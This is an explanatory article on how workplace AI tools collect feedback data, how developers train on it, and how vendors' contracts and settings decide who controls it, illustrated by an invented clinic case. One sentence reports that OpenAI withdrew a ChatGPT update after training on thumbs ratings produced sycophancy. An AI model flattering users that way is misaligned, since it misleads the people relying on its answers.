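# Who controls the feedback data that workplace AI tools send back to developers

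## What workplace AI tools send back and how it is used in training

Workplace AI tools are programs that draft messages, write code, summarise meetings or answer questions for people at work. Most of them run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. The tools record how they are used, and some of these records show whether the output was any good. For example, a user might click thumbs down, delete half of a draft, or ask the same question again in different words. These records are called feedback data, whether or not the user meant to give an opinion.

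Companies that train models want feedback data because the alternative is expensive. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) points out that these companies usually hire annotators to compare answers or write good ones. Someone who fixes a draft at work does so for her own purposes, and the developer doesn't have to pay her. But the feedback data also describes the worker, her employer's business and often a customer or patient who has never heard of the tool. People disagree about who should decide what happens to this data.

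In an invented example, Denise answers messages for a chain of private clinics. A patient writes to complain that he paid twice for one blood test. The AI tool in Denise's help-desk software looks up his account and drafts a reply that promises a refund within three days. Denise asks the tool for a shorter version, dislikes that too, and rewrites the reply herself to say that refunds take ten working days but go faster if he phones the branch before Thursday. She sends her version, clicks thumbs down on the draft and types "wrong refund time", finishing 94 seconds after she started.

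### Five kinds of data

Customer content is the contract term for what a business customer's users put into a tool and what the tool returns. The customer is the organisation that buys the tool, which here means the clinics, not the patient. Customer content includes the patient's message, the AI draft and the account details that the tool fetched without Denise typing them. Many tools search an employer's files before they answer. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a support system built at Airbnb that draws on internal policies, past cases and the status of a guest's reservation. Of the five kinds, customer content exposes the most about outsiders. Here it includes the name and blood test of a patient who has no account with the tool's maker and no settings page to visit.

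Explicit feedback is a judgement that the user gives on purpose, such as Denise's thumbs down and her three-word comment. An engineer can learn very little from a thumbs up or down without seeing what it refers to, so tools tend to attach the surrounding material. According to Microsoft, the first click in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office programs, sends only the up-or-down choice, but pressing Submit in the pane that follows also sends the prompt and the response. If the user agrees, the feedback can also include the chat history, files that Copilot drew on (including passages that never appeared in the answer) and log files with the user's name, email address or IP address.

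Implicit feedback is a judgement inferred from a user's behaviour. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of copying an answer, closing the session after reading it, and starting again with a better prompt. Denise gave two such signals before she clicked the thumb icon, by asking for another version and by not sending the draft.

Researchers draw the line between implicit and explicit feedback in different places. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, count remarks made during a chat as implicit, whether the user rephrases the request, points out an error, supplies the correction or asks for something missing. Ai and colleagues classify a message that tells the system what went wrong as explicit. Whether the worker realises she is grading something matters more for control than this classification. She knows it when she clicks a thumbs-up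 or thumbs-down, but when she sends a follow-up message she is probably just trying to get the job done. Over months, these signals give a fairly detailed picture of how often a worker overrules the tool, how fast she does so, and on which subjects she needs help.

A human-in-the-loop correction is a change that a worker makes to an AI output as part of the job. Denise gave implicit feedback by rewriting the draft, and her new text is the correction. The correction is more useful because it contains the right answer. It also contains things that the clinics may never have written down, such as the tip about phoning before Thursday. Airbnb explicitly asked its support agents for this kind of knowledge. They flagged any missing information they relied on, including unrecorded best practices, and annotated about 11 cases a day alongside their normal work. An employer that thinks of its know-how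 only as stored documents may not notice that it is also leaving the company in corrected emails.

Telemetry is the automatic record of how people use software, such as clicks, timings, errors and features opened. Denise's 94 seconds are an example. Telemetry usually holds little about patients or callers, though file names and page titles can reveal information about them. But it can hold a lot about workers. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) describes an experimental plug-in for programmers that logged 35 measures of activity every minute, including typing speed and movement between files. A small language model also inferred every minute whether the programmer was writing new code or looking for a bug. The researchers treated any rejection of a suggestion within 0.3 seconds as a blind dismissal.

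Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid online workers who were reading chatbot answers and tracked their gaze through their webcams. They then trained a model to predict from this data which answers people preferred. Telemetry becomes implicit feedback once someone finds a way to infer judgements from it, even if the record itself has not changed, so a firm cannot settle permanently which of its logs count as feedback.

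### Who can see the data and who can switch it off

Denise uses a tool that her employer bought from a vendor. The developer is the company that trained the underlying model, and it may or may not be the vendor. A cloud host owns the computers that run most of this.

Denise has the least control. She can choose not to click the thumb or attach files, but she cannot stop the software from timing her. GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, sells a coding assistant also named Copilot. On an older, undated page, GitHub told its business users that it required their engagement data, including which suggestions they accept or dismiss, and would keep collecting it whenever they used the product.

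The administrator, the person in the employer's organisation who can change its data-sharing settings, controls most of the options. In Microsoft 365, an administrator can remove the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, or keep them and stop employees from attaching log files and content samples to their feedback. Microsoft lists the setting that permits those attachments as "On". Microsoft says administrators with the right role can read, export and delete employees' feedback with names attached, while other administrators see it without names. Copilot Chat logs prompts and responses, and Microsoft gives administrators tools to search them. GitHub's *About Copilot usage metrics* describes usage figures for employers, including figures for individual users.

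Administrators can also submit employees' conversations as feedback. Microsoft lets an administrator enter up to five employees' email addresses, choose up to 30 conversations from a 30-day window, and send the logs. A worker's chats could therefore reach the vendor even if she never clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

The vendor writes the software, so it decides what the software can record and chooses the default settings. Microsoft's practice for United States government customers shows how much of this is the vendor's choice. For these customers, Microsoft collects no prompts, responses, screenshots or diagnostic logs with feedback in any configuration. Unless an administrator changes the setting, users can only click thumbs up or thumbs down or pick a problem from a list.

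A developer that is separate from the tool's vendor may see less than people assume. Denise's request goes to the developer's model, which returns a draft, but she rewrites that draft in the vendor's help-desk software. Unless the vendor passes her correction on, the developer has only the request and the draft, and can't tell what she did with it. Follow-up messages are an exception, because the model has to process them to respond. The gap between what the vendor and the developer see is smaller when both belong to one corporate group. GitHub, for instance, may share interaction data from its individual plans with Microsoft but does not share it with outside model providers. At Airbnb, the company that ran the support operation also retrained the model, so the feedback from support agents stayed largely inside one firm.

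The cloud host stores and processes the data and normally has no reason to read any of it, but the host is one more place from which data can leak. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025), which the outside expert Isabel Barbera wrote for the European Data Protection Board, lists dependence on external cloud infrastructure among the risks of these systems.

European data-protection law distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. When the tool drafts a reply for Denise, the clinics are normally the controller and the vendor is a processor. If the vendor then uses the exchange to train a model for its own purposes, it may itself count as a controller, with a controller's legal duties.

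For Denise's 94 seconds, the records and their possible destinations look like this:

| Record | Kind | Where it may go |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's message, his account details and the AI draft | Customer content | Through the vendor's servers to the developer's model, probably on a cloud host's machines; also into logs that the clinics' administrator can search |
| The thumbs down and "wrong refund time" | Explicit feedback | To the vendor's product team, often with the prompt and draft attached; the administrator may see it with Denise's name |
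| The request for a shorter version, and the decision not to send the draft | Implicit feedback | The request goes to the developer's model; the decision goes into the vendor's usage records |
| The reply that Denise wrote | Human-in-the-loop correction | Into the clinics' files and, if the vendor runs the editor, the vendor's; from there possibly into a training set |
| The 94 seconds, the clicks, the software version | Telemetry | To the vendor's analysts, and perhaps to a dashboard for Denise's manager |

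### From capture to training

The software first logs the prompt, the response, an identifier for the user and what happened next. How long each is kept depends on the type of data. Microsoft reports that, on GitHub Copilot's business plans, it retains no prompts or suggestions from the code editor. It keeps engagement data for two years and feedback for as long as the purpose requires, so feedback can outlast the suggestion it refers to.

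Someone then has to filter the logs, because raw feedback contains many errors. People click the wrong thumb, or reject a good answer because they are in a hurry. At Airbnb, human reviewers and a language model compared agents' feedback on a draft with the reply they then sent to the customer. Automatic filtering removed 14.3% of the examples meant for the system's search component and 34.5% of those meant for the model that writes replies. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by a Microsoft team, reports that simple rules let weak code edits through and discarded useful ones, so the team had a language model judge each candidate.

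De-identification means removing or altering details that would show which person or firm the data came from. Software might replace the patient's name with a placeholder and delete his account number. Companies qualify their promises to do this. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), for example, commits to it "when possible". Barbera's report for the EDPB warns that weak anonymisation can let data about identifiable people into training sets. In the clinic case, a double charge for one blood test at a particular branch on a particular day might still identify the patient. Some records are not de-identified, since an engineer investigating a fault may need the details that would be removed.

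Developers can also use feedback for debugging, which means finding and fixing faults, without training the model. An engineer reads Denise's comment, discovers that the tool has been quoting an old refund policy, and replaces the document, leaving the model unchanged. Microsoft describes its own use of feedback mostly as a way to find problems and decide which to fix first.

Evaluation means testing versions of the tool. The vendor might keep the patient's question as a test case and check whether the next version gets the refund time right. Or it could give two versions to two groups of users and compare their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The Copilot team sorted recorded editing situations by whether the programmer had accepted an earlier suggestion, rejected it or received none. It then had a language model judge a new model's suggestion for each situation.

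Supervised fine-tuning is further training on examples of good answers. The developer takes a working model, feeds in the patient's message together with Denise's reply, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make similar replies more likely. The training sets can be small, and the one for the Copilot model held 17,454 examples, many of them partly synthetic.

A reward model is a second model that learns from human judgements to score outputs. Denise's case supplies one pair of replies, with her version rated better than the draft. Once trained on enough such pairs, the reward model can score replies that no person has rated. Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs, as Airbnb did.

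In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to the same prompt, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores can come from a reward model, from a language model with a list of criteria, or more or less directly from users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as one source of scores, in an update that it withdrew within days.

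One correction can serve all of these methods. According to Misra and colleagues, an edit provides a finished text to imitate, a pair of texts from which to learn a preference, and a measure of how much the user had to change, which training can aim to reduce. Training doesn't require a rating either, and Denise's request for a shorter version would be enough. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) compared how probable each word of a model's answer was before and after they added the user's next message to the prompt. Words that became less probable were presumably part of the problem, and training pushed the model away from them.

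"Used to improve the service" therefore covers much more than "used to train the model". A vendor could promise the clinics never to train on their data and, without breaking that promise, still have an engineer read Denise's comment, keep the patient's message as a test case and choose between two models by counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Testing and training also overlap. The Copilot team had an automatic grader, a language model with written instructions for judging code suggestions. Over 24 rounds, the team revised those instructions so that the grader's verdicts agreed better with signals such as users' acceptances and dismissals. The same grader then provided the rewards in reinforcement learning. The usage records therefore influenced the training even where the model never trained on them as examples. The people who draft a contract would have to specify whether that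 counts as training on user data.

Under opt-in, a company uses data only after someone agrees, while under opt-out it can use the data until someone objects. Business products commonly come with a no-training default, which is the vendor's promise not to train on customer content unless the customer agrees. Feedback can have separate rules. On OpenAI's services for individuals, if a person who has opted out of training clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

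### Four views of who should decide

Some people think the employer should control feedback data through its contract with the vendor, since the employer buys the tool and is responsible for the work. Others would let vendors learn from all customers by default, arguing that everyone gets a better model and anyone who objects can opt out. A third group would give control to the individuals the data describes, including both Denise and the patient, and rely on privacy law to protect it. A fourth would have workers decide together, through a union or similar body, and be paid for what their corrections contribute to the model, because Denise alone has little power to bargain with her employer or the vendor.

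## The view that the customer's contract settles who controls the data

On this view, control over feedback data is an ordinary matter of buying and selling. The clinics that employ Denise choose a tool, read the vendor's terms, bargain over the ones they dislike, and sign. The vendor can then use the data only as the contract allows.

This view has good arguments behind it. The clinics can pay a lawyer to read the terms, which Denise probably can't do. Employers commonly own what employees write as part of their job, so her reply about the refund is the clinics' document, like a letter on their headed paper. The clinics also owe the patient confidentiality, which would be hard to keep if, say, 200 employees each decided which conversations to send to a software company.

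OpenAI, Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models), Microsoft and Google also promise business customers that, by default, they won't train their main models on the customers' data. OpenAI tells these customers on its enterprise privacy page, "You own and control your data".

A buyer with some bargaining power can ask for more. *Key Considerations When Allowing a Vendor to Train Its AI Models*, a June 2026 guide from the law firm Morgan Lewis, suggests banning training outright, limiting it to certain kinds of data or to the customer's own model, auditing the vendor, and requiring training to stop when the contract ends.

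### What the four companies promise

The four promises sound alike but cover different things. OpenAI's Services Agreement (May 2025 version) says the company will not use customer content "to develop or improve the Services, unless Customer explicitly ...". Read literally, this rules out more than training, so OpenAI couldn't keep the patient's complaint as a test case for its next model. It can still use content to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) contained the same promise without the exception for customers who agree, so a flat ban has become a default that the customer can change.

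Anthropic's clause is shorter and reads, "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services." ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' contracts, reproduces the clause on its page *Anthropic Commercial Terms* and gives June 17, 2025 as the date the terms took effect. The clause restricts training, but whether Anthropic may use the content for testing or debugging depends on the rest of the contract.

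In its Product Terms, Microsoft promises not to use customer data to train "any generative AI foundation model" without the customer's documented instructions. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that a company builds products on. A small program that decides when to show a suggestion is probably not one, so Microsoft could train it on customer data without breaking this promise, though its separate data-protection addendum sets other limits. Google promises not to train or fine-tune the generative models behind Workspace, its office suite, on customer data without prior permission or instruction.

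All four promises concern content, and much feedback data arguably isn't content. The patient's message and the AI draft are clearly customer content under OpenAI's agreement, but Denise's 94 seconds and her thumbs down may not be. A separate clause in the agreement lets OpenAI use "Feedback", meaning any feedback the customer provides about the services, "without restriction or compensation". The agreement doesn't settle which rule applies when a rating arrives with a whole conversation attached. If Denise's corrected reply stays with the help-desk vendor, only the clinics' contract with that vendor governs it.

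### The agreement, the help page and the setting

Employers can most easily enforce what is in the agreement itself. OpenAI ranks the documents that make up its agreement, with the order form first, then the service-specific terms, the main agreement and its policies. Help pages aren't on the list, so a customer that relied on a help page's assurances might have trouble enforcing them under the contract.

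Public promises still have some legal weight in the United States. *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses*, a PYMNTS article about subscription software, describes a February 2024 warning to companies from the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection regulator. The commission said that quietly rewriting privacy commitments to permit AI training may be unfair or deceptive.

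Vendors can also change an agreement after a customer accepts it. OpenAI gives 30 days' notice of most changes that it judges material, and treats a customer who keeps using the service as having accepted them. Customers with a signed order form mostly keep their old terms, so a firm that negotiated and signed is better protected than one that clicked "I agree". Microsoft fixes its terms for the length of a subscription but can attach new ones to new features.

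The promise is hard to enforce. A customer can request an auditor's report on OpenAI's security controls once a year, but the agreement gives it no right to inspect what goes into a training set. With a few exceptions, such as gross negligence, OpenAI also caps its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Clinics that paid $40,000 for the year could recover only about that amount, even if the breach cost them more.

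A change to the administrator's settings can count as the consent that the contract requires. OpenAI needs the customer's explicit agreement before it trains on content, and it accepts a settings change as that agreement, so the lawyer who negotiated the contract may never hear about it.

Some settings are on before anyone reviews them. For example, Microsoft has a setting that lets Copilot use Anthropic's models inside its office programs. It is on by default for organisations in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the EFTA countries whose accounts were created after March 25, 2026. Organisations there with older accounts have to check their own default. The setting adds another company's models to the systems that handle the customer's documents, though it doesn't permit training.

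### What a click on the feedback button can release

The training ban in Anthropic's terms, as ConductAtlas quotes it, has no exception for feedback. The exception appears on Anthropic's help page *Is my data used for model training?* When someone clicks thumbs up or down in a commercial product, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years. It may use the conversation for research, to study user behaviour and to train models. It first removes the link to the user's and customer's IDs, and it doesn't combine the conversation with the user's other chats. Raw files from connected services such as Google Drive aren't included unless someone has copied their text into the chat.

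Suppose Denise worked directly in Claude and kept one chat open all morning while she dealt with six patients. A thumbs down on the sixth draft would send Anthropic all six cases. Removing her ID would not by itself remove the patients' names from the text.

The clinics' lawyers accepted a contract that bans training, but any employee can lift the ban for a whole conversation by sending feedback that complains about a refund date. The employee would be giving the developer her employer's content, most of it about other people. This is a problem for the view that the contract settles who controls the data. An owner of a Team or Enterprise account can prevent such sharing by turning off the "Rate chats" setting, so the employer has the final say if the owner knows the setting exists.

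Other companies collect ratings on different terms. Google keeps feedback from Workspace users for up to 18 months and uses it to fix bugs, spot trends and improve safety features, but not to train the generative models behind Workspace. It receives the prompt, the output and any source documents with the rating only if the user leaves the boxes for sharing them ticked. Microsoft said on an older help page that it uses optional feedback to improve Copilot but not to train the foundation models. Anthropic could presumably also use feedback to improve its products without training models on it.

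*Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* sets out OpenAI's rule for its Playground, a web page where business customers try out its models. The thumbs-down button appears only after an owner of the organisation's account enables it. A user who clicks it can then choose to send OpenAI the conversation up to that point, including uploaded files.

| Company | Default promise about business content | Treatment of ratings |
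|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Won't use it to develop or improve its services | In the Playground, no button until an owner enables it; OpenAI may then train on what users submit |
| Anthropic | Won't train models on it | Keeps the whole conversation for up to 5 years and may train on it; an owner can remove the button |
| Microsoft | Won't train generative foundation models on it | Uses feedback to improve Copilot, but not to train the foundation models |
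| Google | Won't train or fine-tune the generative models behind Workspace on it | Keeps feedback for up to 18 months; doesn't train those models on it |

### Switches that release everything

An employer can also agree to share far more than a rated conversation. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a customer can turn on a setting to join the Development Partner Program, which lets Anthropic use the data the customer submits, including to train models. Joining is the customer's choice, and the clause mentions no payment.

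OpenAI has separate switches for feedback, for evaluation and fine-tuning data, and for the inputs and outputs that pass through its API. An API, or application programming interface, lets one company's software send requests to another's. The switches are all off by default, and only an owner of the organisation's account can turn them on, for all projects or selected ones.

By sharing data, the organisation confirms that it has "the appropriate permissions" for OpenAI to use it. OpenAI also asks customers not to include sensitive, confidential or proprietary information. The clinics could hardly comply unless they set up a separate project that contains no patients' messages. An owner can turn sharing off at any time, but OpenAI's page describes no way to take back data already shared.

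Trying an unfinished feature can have a similar effect. In its service-specific terms of October 2026, Google reserves the right to use customer data, including personal data, from pre-release Workspace features to develop and improve those features and any Google products used with them. Google bars customers from using these features to process health information covered by American medical-privacy law, and generally limits government customers to test data. The clause doesn't mention model training, so a customer would have to read it alongside Google's separate promise not to train without permission.

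Retention promises have exceptions as well. Some customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the developer doesn't keep their prompts and responses. But Anthropic may retain inputs and outputs from models it designates as "Covered Models", and review them for safety, even if it had promised otherwise. A customer can therefore lose a protection it negotiated by choosing one of these models, though the exception doesn't allow Anthropic to train on the data.

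### What the free tokens are worth

OpenAI gives some customers free use of its models in return for their API traffic. Developers bill for model use by the token, a short piece of text. An eligible organisation gets up to 1 million free tokens a day on a group of larger models and 10 million on a group of smaller ones. In the two lowest usage tiers, the daily limits are 250,000 tokens on the larger models and 2.5 million on the smaller ones. The offer isn't open to Enterprise customers or to those with zero data retention, and OpenAI can end it with 30 days' notice.

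The allowance's value depends on the model's list price. For every dollar a model costs per million tokens, the full allowance is worth $1 a day ($365 a year) for larger models and $10 a day ($3,650 a year) for smaller ones.

In an example with invented prices, a larger model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and four fifths of the clinics' tokens are input. The average price is then $3.60 per million, so the daily allowance is worth $3.60, or $1,314 a year. If a smaller model costs an average of 50 cents per million, its allowance adds $5 a day, or $1,825 a year. Clinics that used every free token every day would save $3,139 a year, which is less than $16 for each of 200 employees.

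OpenAI limits the free tokens it gives organisations for sharing data, but they still share whatever they send beyond that limit. If an organisation sends 50 million tokens a day to the larger models through a shared project, it shares all 50 million with OpenAI, gets about 1 million free and pays the normal price for the rest.

The saving goes to whoever holds the account with OpenAI, which may not be the employer. Suppose Denise's help-desk vendor buys access to OpenAI's models and builds them into its program. The vendor is then OpenAI's customer, and Denise is an "end user" of the vendor's application. The vendor could turn on sharing and collect the free tokens, unless its contract with the clinics forbids sharing. The clinics would benefit only if the vendor lowered its price. Neither Denise nor the patient would get anything, although the data OpenAI receives would include her request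 and his complaint.

An employer that relies on its contract therefore also has to consider where its vendor sends the data. It needs the help-desk vendor to promise not to opt in to sharing data with the vendor's own suppliers. Morgan Lewis advises buyers to find out whether a vendor uses another company's foundation model.

### Who may learn from the outputs

A customer that owns the outputs is still limited in how it can use them. OpenAI assigns whatever rights it has in the outputs to the customer, but forbids the customer to use them to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. Anthropic's archived terms bar customers from using its services to build a competing product, including to train competing models, without its express approval. Microsoft classes outputs as customer data, but bars customers from generating them for the express purpose of training systems with "substantially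 similar functionality" to its own AI services, with some exceptions for models that it hosts.

Developers impose these bans because a rival could otherwise buy a subscription, collect a few million answers and use them to copy abilities that cost far more to develop.

The bans also restrict customers who don't want to become AI companies. If the clinics saved two years of AI drafts along with their staff's corrections, OpenAI would let them use this data to train a model that sorts incoming complaints by topic, as long as they didn't distribute or sell it. It would also let them fine-tune a model that OpenAI offers for that purpose. But if they used the drafts to train their own reply-writing model so that they could stop paying for OpenAI's, that model might well count as a competitor. OpenAI, however, could train on the same exchanges if the clinics opted in to sharing, and could sell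 the improved model to other clinic chains. OpenAI doesn't list the ban among the clauses that survive the end of the contract, so a former customer may have more freedom than a current one.

Many employers would prefer a model that learns from their staff's corrections and serves nobody else. OpenAI offers such models and promises that they are for the customer's use alone. ConductAtlas reproduces a fuller version of the promise, in which OpenAI also agrees not to use these models to train others. The customer has a right to exclusive use, which is less than ownership. The Services Agreement gives the customer a limited right to use the services but no ownership of them, and that right ends as soon as the contract does. After that, the clinics would keep their examples but would probably have to train a new model elsewhere.

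Anthropic treats the examples a customer supplies for fine-tuning as customer content, so the training ban covers them, except when the training is solely for that customer's use of the fine-tuning service. The fine-tuning clause doesn't specify who owns the resulting model. A buyer that cares about ownership should get it in writing, along with what happens to the model when the contract ends.

OpenAI lets account owners opt in to sharing even their fine-tuning data, and gives them a discount on using models tuned by reinforcement learning on that data. Customers that share their evaluations can run up to seven a week for free. If the clinics opted in, OpenAI could learn from the corrections used to tune their model, even though no competitor could use the model itself.

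### Contracts with other vendors

Many workplace tools come from companies much smaller than these four, and the idea of an informed buyer with good default terms looks weaker there. PYMNTS reports that in 92% of AI contracts, the vendor claims rights to use data beyond what it needs to deliver the service, compared with a market average of 63%. It also reports that 17% of AI contracts clearly commit the vendor to following all applicable laws, compared with 36% of ordinary subscription-software contracts. Only 33% of AI vendors protect customers against intellectual-property claims from third parties, compared with an average of 58%.

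PYMNTS attributes these figures to data from TermScout, a company that rates contracts, and to an analysis by CodeX, a center at Stanford Law School. It doesn't give the number of contracts, when they were in force, or whether they were standard forms or negotiated deals. The 92% also covers uses other than training. For example, a vendor that counts how often customers open a feature to plan its next release is using data beyond what it needs to deliver the service. The figures are a reason to read the contract closely, but they don't show how many vendors train on customers' content.

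Older wording in many contracts is a clearer problem. Morgan Lewis points out that most technology services agreements already let the vendor use customer data to improve its products and services. This may have seemed harmless when improvement meant, for example, speeding up a search page. PYMNTS warns that the same wording can extend to AI training unless the customer negotiates a limit. An employer could therefore have permitted AI training years before its vendor had a model to train.

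Owning the data doesn't help much in that situation. Morgan Lewis explains that a company can keep full ownership of its raw data while its vendor builds models that draw on it indefinitely. If the clinics demanded their files back when the contract ended, the vendor could return all of them and still keep a model that had learned from them.

### The worker hasn't signed anything

The main objection to letting the contract decide who controls the data is that the employer's agreeing to it doesn't mean the worker has agreed. Denise may never have seen the terms, and the patient doesn't know they exist.

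The developers make the employer responsible for this gap. OpenAI requires the customer to obtain any consents it needs from end users, and OpenAI's *Service terms* repeat the duty for administrators who read or share employees' content. Anthropic makes its business customers responsible for "any necessary User consents" and for any notices that the law requires. Google does much the same for pre-release features. Where the law doesn't require consent, none is "necessary" under these clauses, so the employer can share the data without asking employees.

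Denise and the patient also could not enforce the promises that the employer did obtain, because OpenAI's agreement gives no rights to third parties. If OpenAI trained on the patient's complaint without permission, the clinics could bring a claim for breach of contract, but the patient would have to rely on privacy law, which might treat OpenAI as a controller.

Defenders of the contract view reply that employers are responsible for the tools their staff use. Employers choose email systems and accounting software without asking their staff, and few people think each employee should negotiate with the maker of the spreadsheet program. Employers also carry the risk, since OpenAI holds the customer responsible for everything that happens under its account and requires it to guarantee that it has the rights to whatever its staff type in. If an outsider brings a claim over customer content, the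 customer has to cover OpenAI's costs. Someone has to decide about the patient's message, and the clinics have good reason to be careful because they would probably have to pay if the decision went wrong.

This reply is strong where the data concerns the business and its patients. The clinics and Denise both want to keep blood tests out of a training set, and the clinics are better placed to insist on it. The reply is much weaker for data about Denise herself, such as how often she overrules the tool and how long she takes. Her employer may want those records for its own purposes, so it can't simply represent her when it negotiates over them. The same problem applies to her corrections. If the clinics accept free tokens for traffic that includes them, the clinics save money, and nothing in OpenAI's terms requires them to share the savings with her.

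## The view that vendors should learn from all customers by default

Some vendors use their customers' data to improve AI unless the customer objects. In 2026, GitHub adopted this approach for its individual plans, as did the software company Atlassian for most of its business customers. Zoom in 2023 and Slack in 2024 had reworded their terms after customers read them as permission to train AI on calls and messages.

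### The vendors' case

GitHub built its first Copilot models from public data and hand-made code samples. Public code is mostly finished, so it leaves out the suggestions that programmers delete and the comments they type to clarify what they want from the tool. GitHub later added data from Microsoft employees' use of Copilot and reports "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates in several languages, but it published no figures with the claim. It concluded that usage data from the public would help with a wider range of work. That is plausible, since Microsoft's programmers work for one very large company, and their work probably has little in common with that of a two-person firm that maintains websites for restaurants.

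Critics can also use the Microsoft data to support their case. GitHub improved its models with data from inside its own corporate group, so it had at least one source of real use besides its customers, and it could have paid outside programmers for more.

Atlassian makes a similar case for office work. It sells the task tracker Jira, the document-sharing program Confluence and the help-desk program Jira Service Management, and its AI assistant is called Rovo. Atlassian's *What types of data does my organization contribute?* gives the example of someone who asks Rovo what "ML" stands for. The right answer is probably "machine learning" at a software company and "maximum load" at a factory, and data from many customers can help Rovo choose. Atlassian also wants to use implicit feedback to learn which follow-up questions lead people to complete a task.

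Small customers may gain the most from pooling data. A firm with 12 employees doesn't produce enough searches to train its own search model, but it can use one trained on data from thousands of other firms. Letting firms withhold their data and still use the improved product would create a free-rider problem. Each firm would have some reason to withhold its data, and the pool might shrink until it was useless.

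Vendors also have a practical reason to prefer opt-out, which neither company gives in its announcement. Most people never open the privacy settings of the programs they use. If a vendor waited for customers to opt in, it would get little data, and most of it would come from the unusual minority who change their settings.

### GitHub's individual plans

On March 25, 2026, GitHub announced that it would start training on data from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ on April 24 unless users opted out. Until then, GitHub had clearly stated that it didn't train on data from any plan, according to Classmethod's *I checked the settings since interaction data from GitHub Copilot Free/Pro/Pro+* (2026), a programmer's blog post.

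The data includes nearly everything that passes between the programmer and the tool. GitHub may collect prompts, the code around the cursor, comments, documentation, file names, how a user moves around a project, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also collects the suggestions that users accept or modify, so it gets their corrections as well as their ratings.

GitHub leaves out Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise, the plans that organisations buy, and any work in repositories (stores of project code) that an enterprise owns. It also leaves out anyone who opts out in the privacy settings. People who had already turned off an older setting that let GitHub collect data for product improvement don't have to opt out again. Users who opt out keep all of Copilot's features.

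GitHub doesn't train on the contents of private repositories "at rest", meaning code that is only stored on its servers. But when a programmer opens a private file and asks Copilot for help, Copilot reads part of the file, and GitHub may train on that part. A private project in daily use could therefore enter a training set a few lines at a time.

Users who don't opt out also license their data to GitHub's affiliates, including Microsoft, and these companies may use it to develop their own AI. Opting out applies to the affiliates too, but only from that point on. GitHub promises to stop collecting data, and users can ask it to delete their personal data, but it doesn't promise to retrain models that have already learned from users' data.

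GitHub plans to add its own employees' data to that of Microsoft's employees. It doesn't say whether either group can refuse.

### Atlassian's business plans

Atlassian's change affects more employers because it applies to organisations that pay for its products. Atlassian previously used an organisation's data to improve that organisation's experience. Since August 17, 2026, it has also used the data to improve its products for all customers.

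Atlassian's *Data practices built for responsible AI* divides the data into two types. In-app data is what people write, such as the text of a Confluence page or the comments on a Jira task. Metadata includes statistics about content, such as how complex a page is or how much effort a team expects a task to take. It also includes what Atlassian calls common patterns, which are words, phrases and topics that turn up across many customers, such as "vacation policy". Atlassian takes these from searches, custom settings and conversations with Rovo, and drops rare phrases. Before using either type of data, it removes names and email addresses and pools the data.

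The default depends on the highest plan that the organisation has. Atlassian's *Data contribution settings* lists these rules:

| Highest plan | Metadata | Can the customer refuse? | In-app data | Can the customer change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | On | No | On | Yes |
| Standard | On | No | On | Yes |
| Premium | On | No | Off | Yes |
| Enterprise | On | Yes | Off | Yes |

An Enterprise subscription to one Atlassian product lets an organisation refuse to share metadata from all of them. For example, a firm with Jira on Enterprise and Confluence on the Free plan can refuse for both. If it later moves to a cheaper plan, Atlassian starts using its metadata after 30 days' notice.

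Only an organisation's administrators can view or change these settings. They can exclude a particular program, or a single area within it, but no setting lets a worker withhold her own pages or chats. Turning off Atlassian's AI features doesn't stop the sharing. Atlassian's *Data contribution FAQs* explains that the two settings are independent, so a firm that has disabled every AI feature may still be helping to improve Atlassian's AI.

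Atlassian excludes government bodies, some financial firms and organisations that use its products under HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. It includes schools and universities, even government-run ones. If Denise's clinics were in the United States and handled patients' complaints in Jira Service Management, they would probably be exempt, but a hotel chain handling a guest's complaint about a double charge probably wouldn't be.

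### Seven years, and the earlier promise

According to Atlassian's *Understand data contribution*, the company may keep contributed data for up to seven years only if it has pooled the data so thoroughly that it no longer associates it with any one customer. This includes the common patterns. UC Today's *Atlassian Ties AI Data Collection Controls to Subscription Tier* reported the seven-year limit without that condition.

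Other data has shorter limits once a customer opts out. Atlassian removes the customer's in-app data from its shared datasets within 30 days and statistics about the customer's content within 90 days. It also promises to retrain any models that learned from this data. UC Today reported a 90-day deadline for retraining, but Atlassian's own page sets none. Even without a deadline, the promise to retrain is stronger than GitHub's promise.

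When a customer opts out, Atlassian stops looking for new patterns in their data but may keep the ones it has already found. It also can't apply a customer's choice of storage region to those patterns. A German firm that has told Atlassian to keep its data in Europe therefore has no guarantee that phrases already in the pool will stay in Europe.

In its AI terms of October 2025, Atlassian (2025) promised not to use what customers typed into its AI features, or the AI's responses, "to train or improve the AI Offerings across customers". It could still learn from a customer's data for that customer's benefit. The promise covered conversations with Rovo, but under its new policy Atlassian has reversed that part of the promise and now draws common patterns from those conversations to improve its products for everyone.

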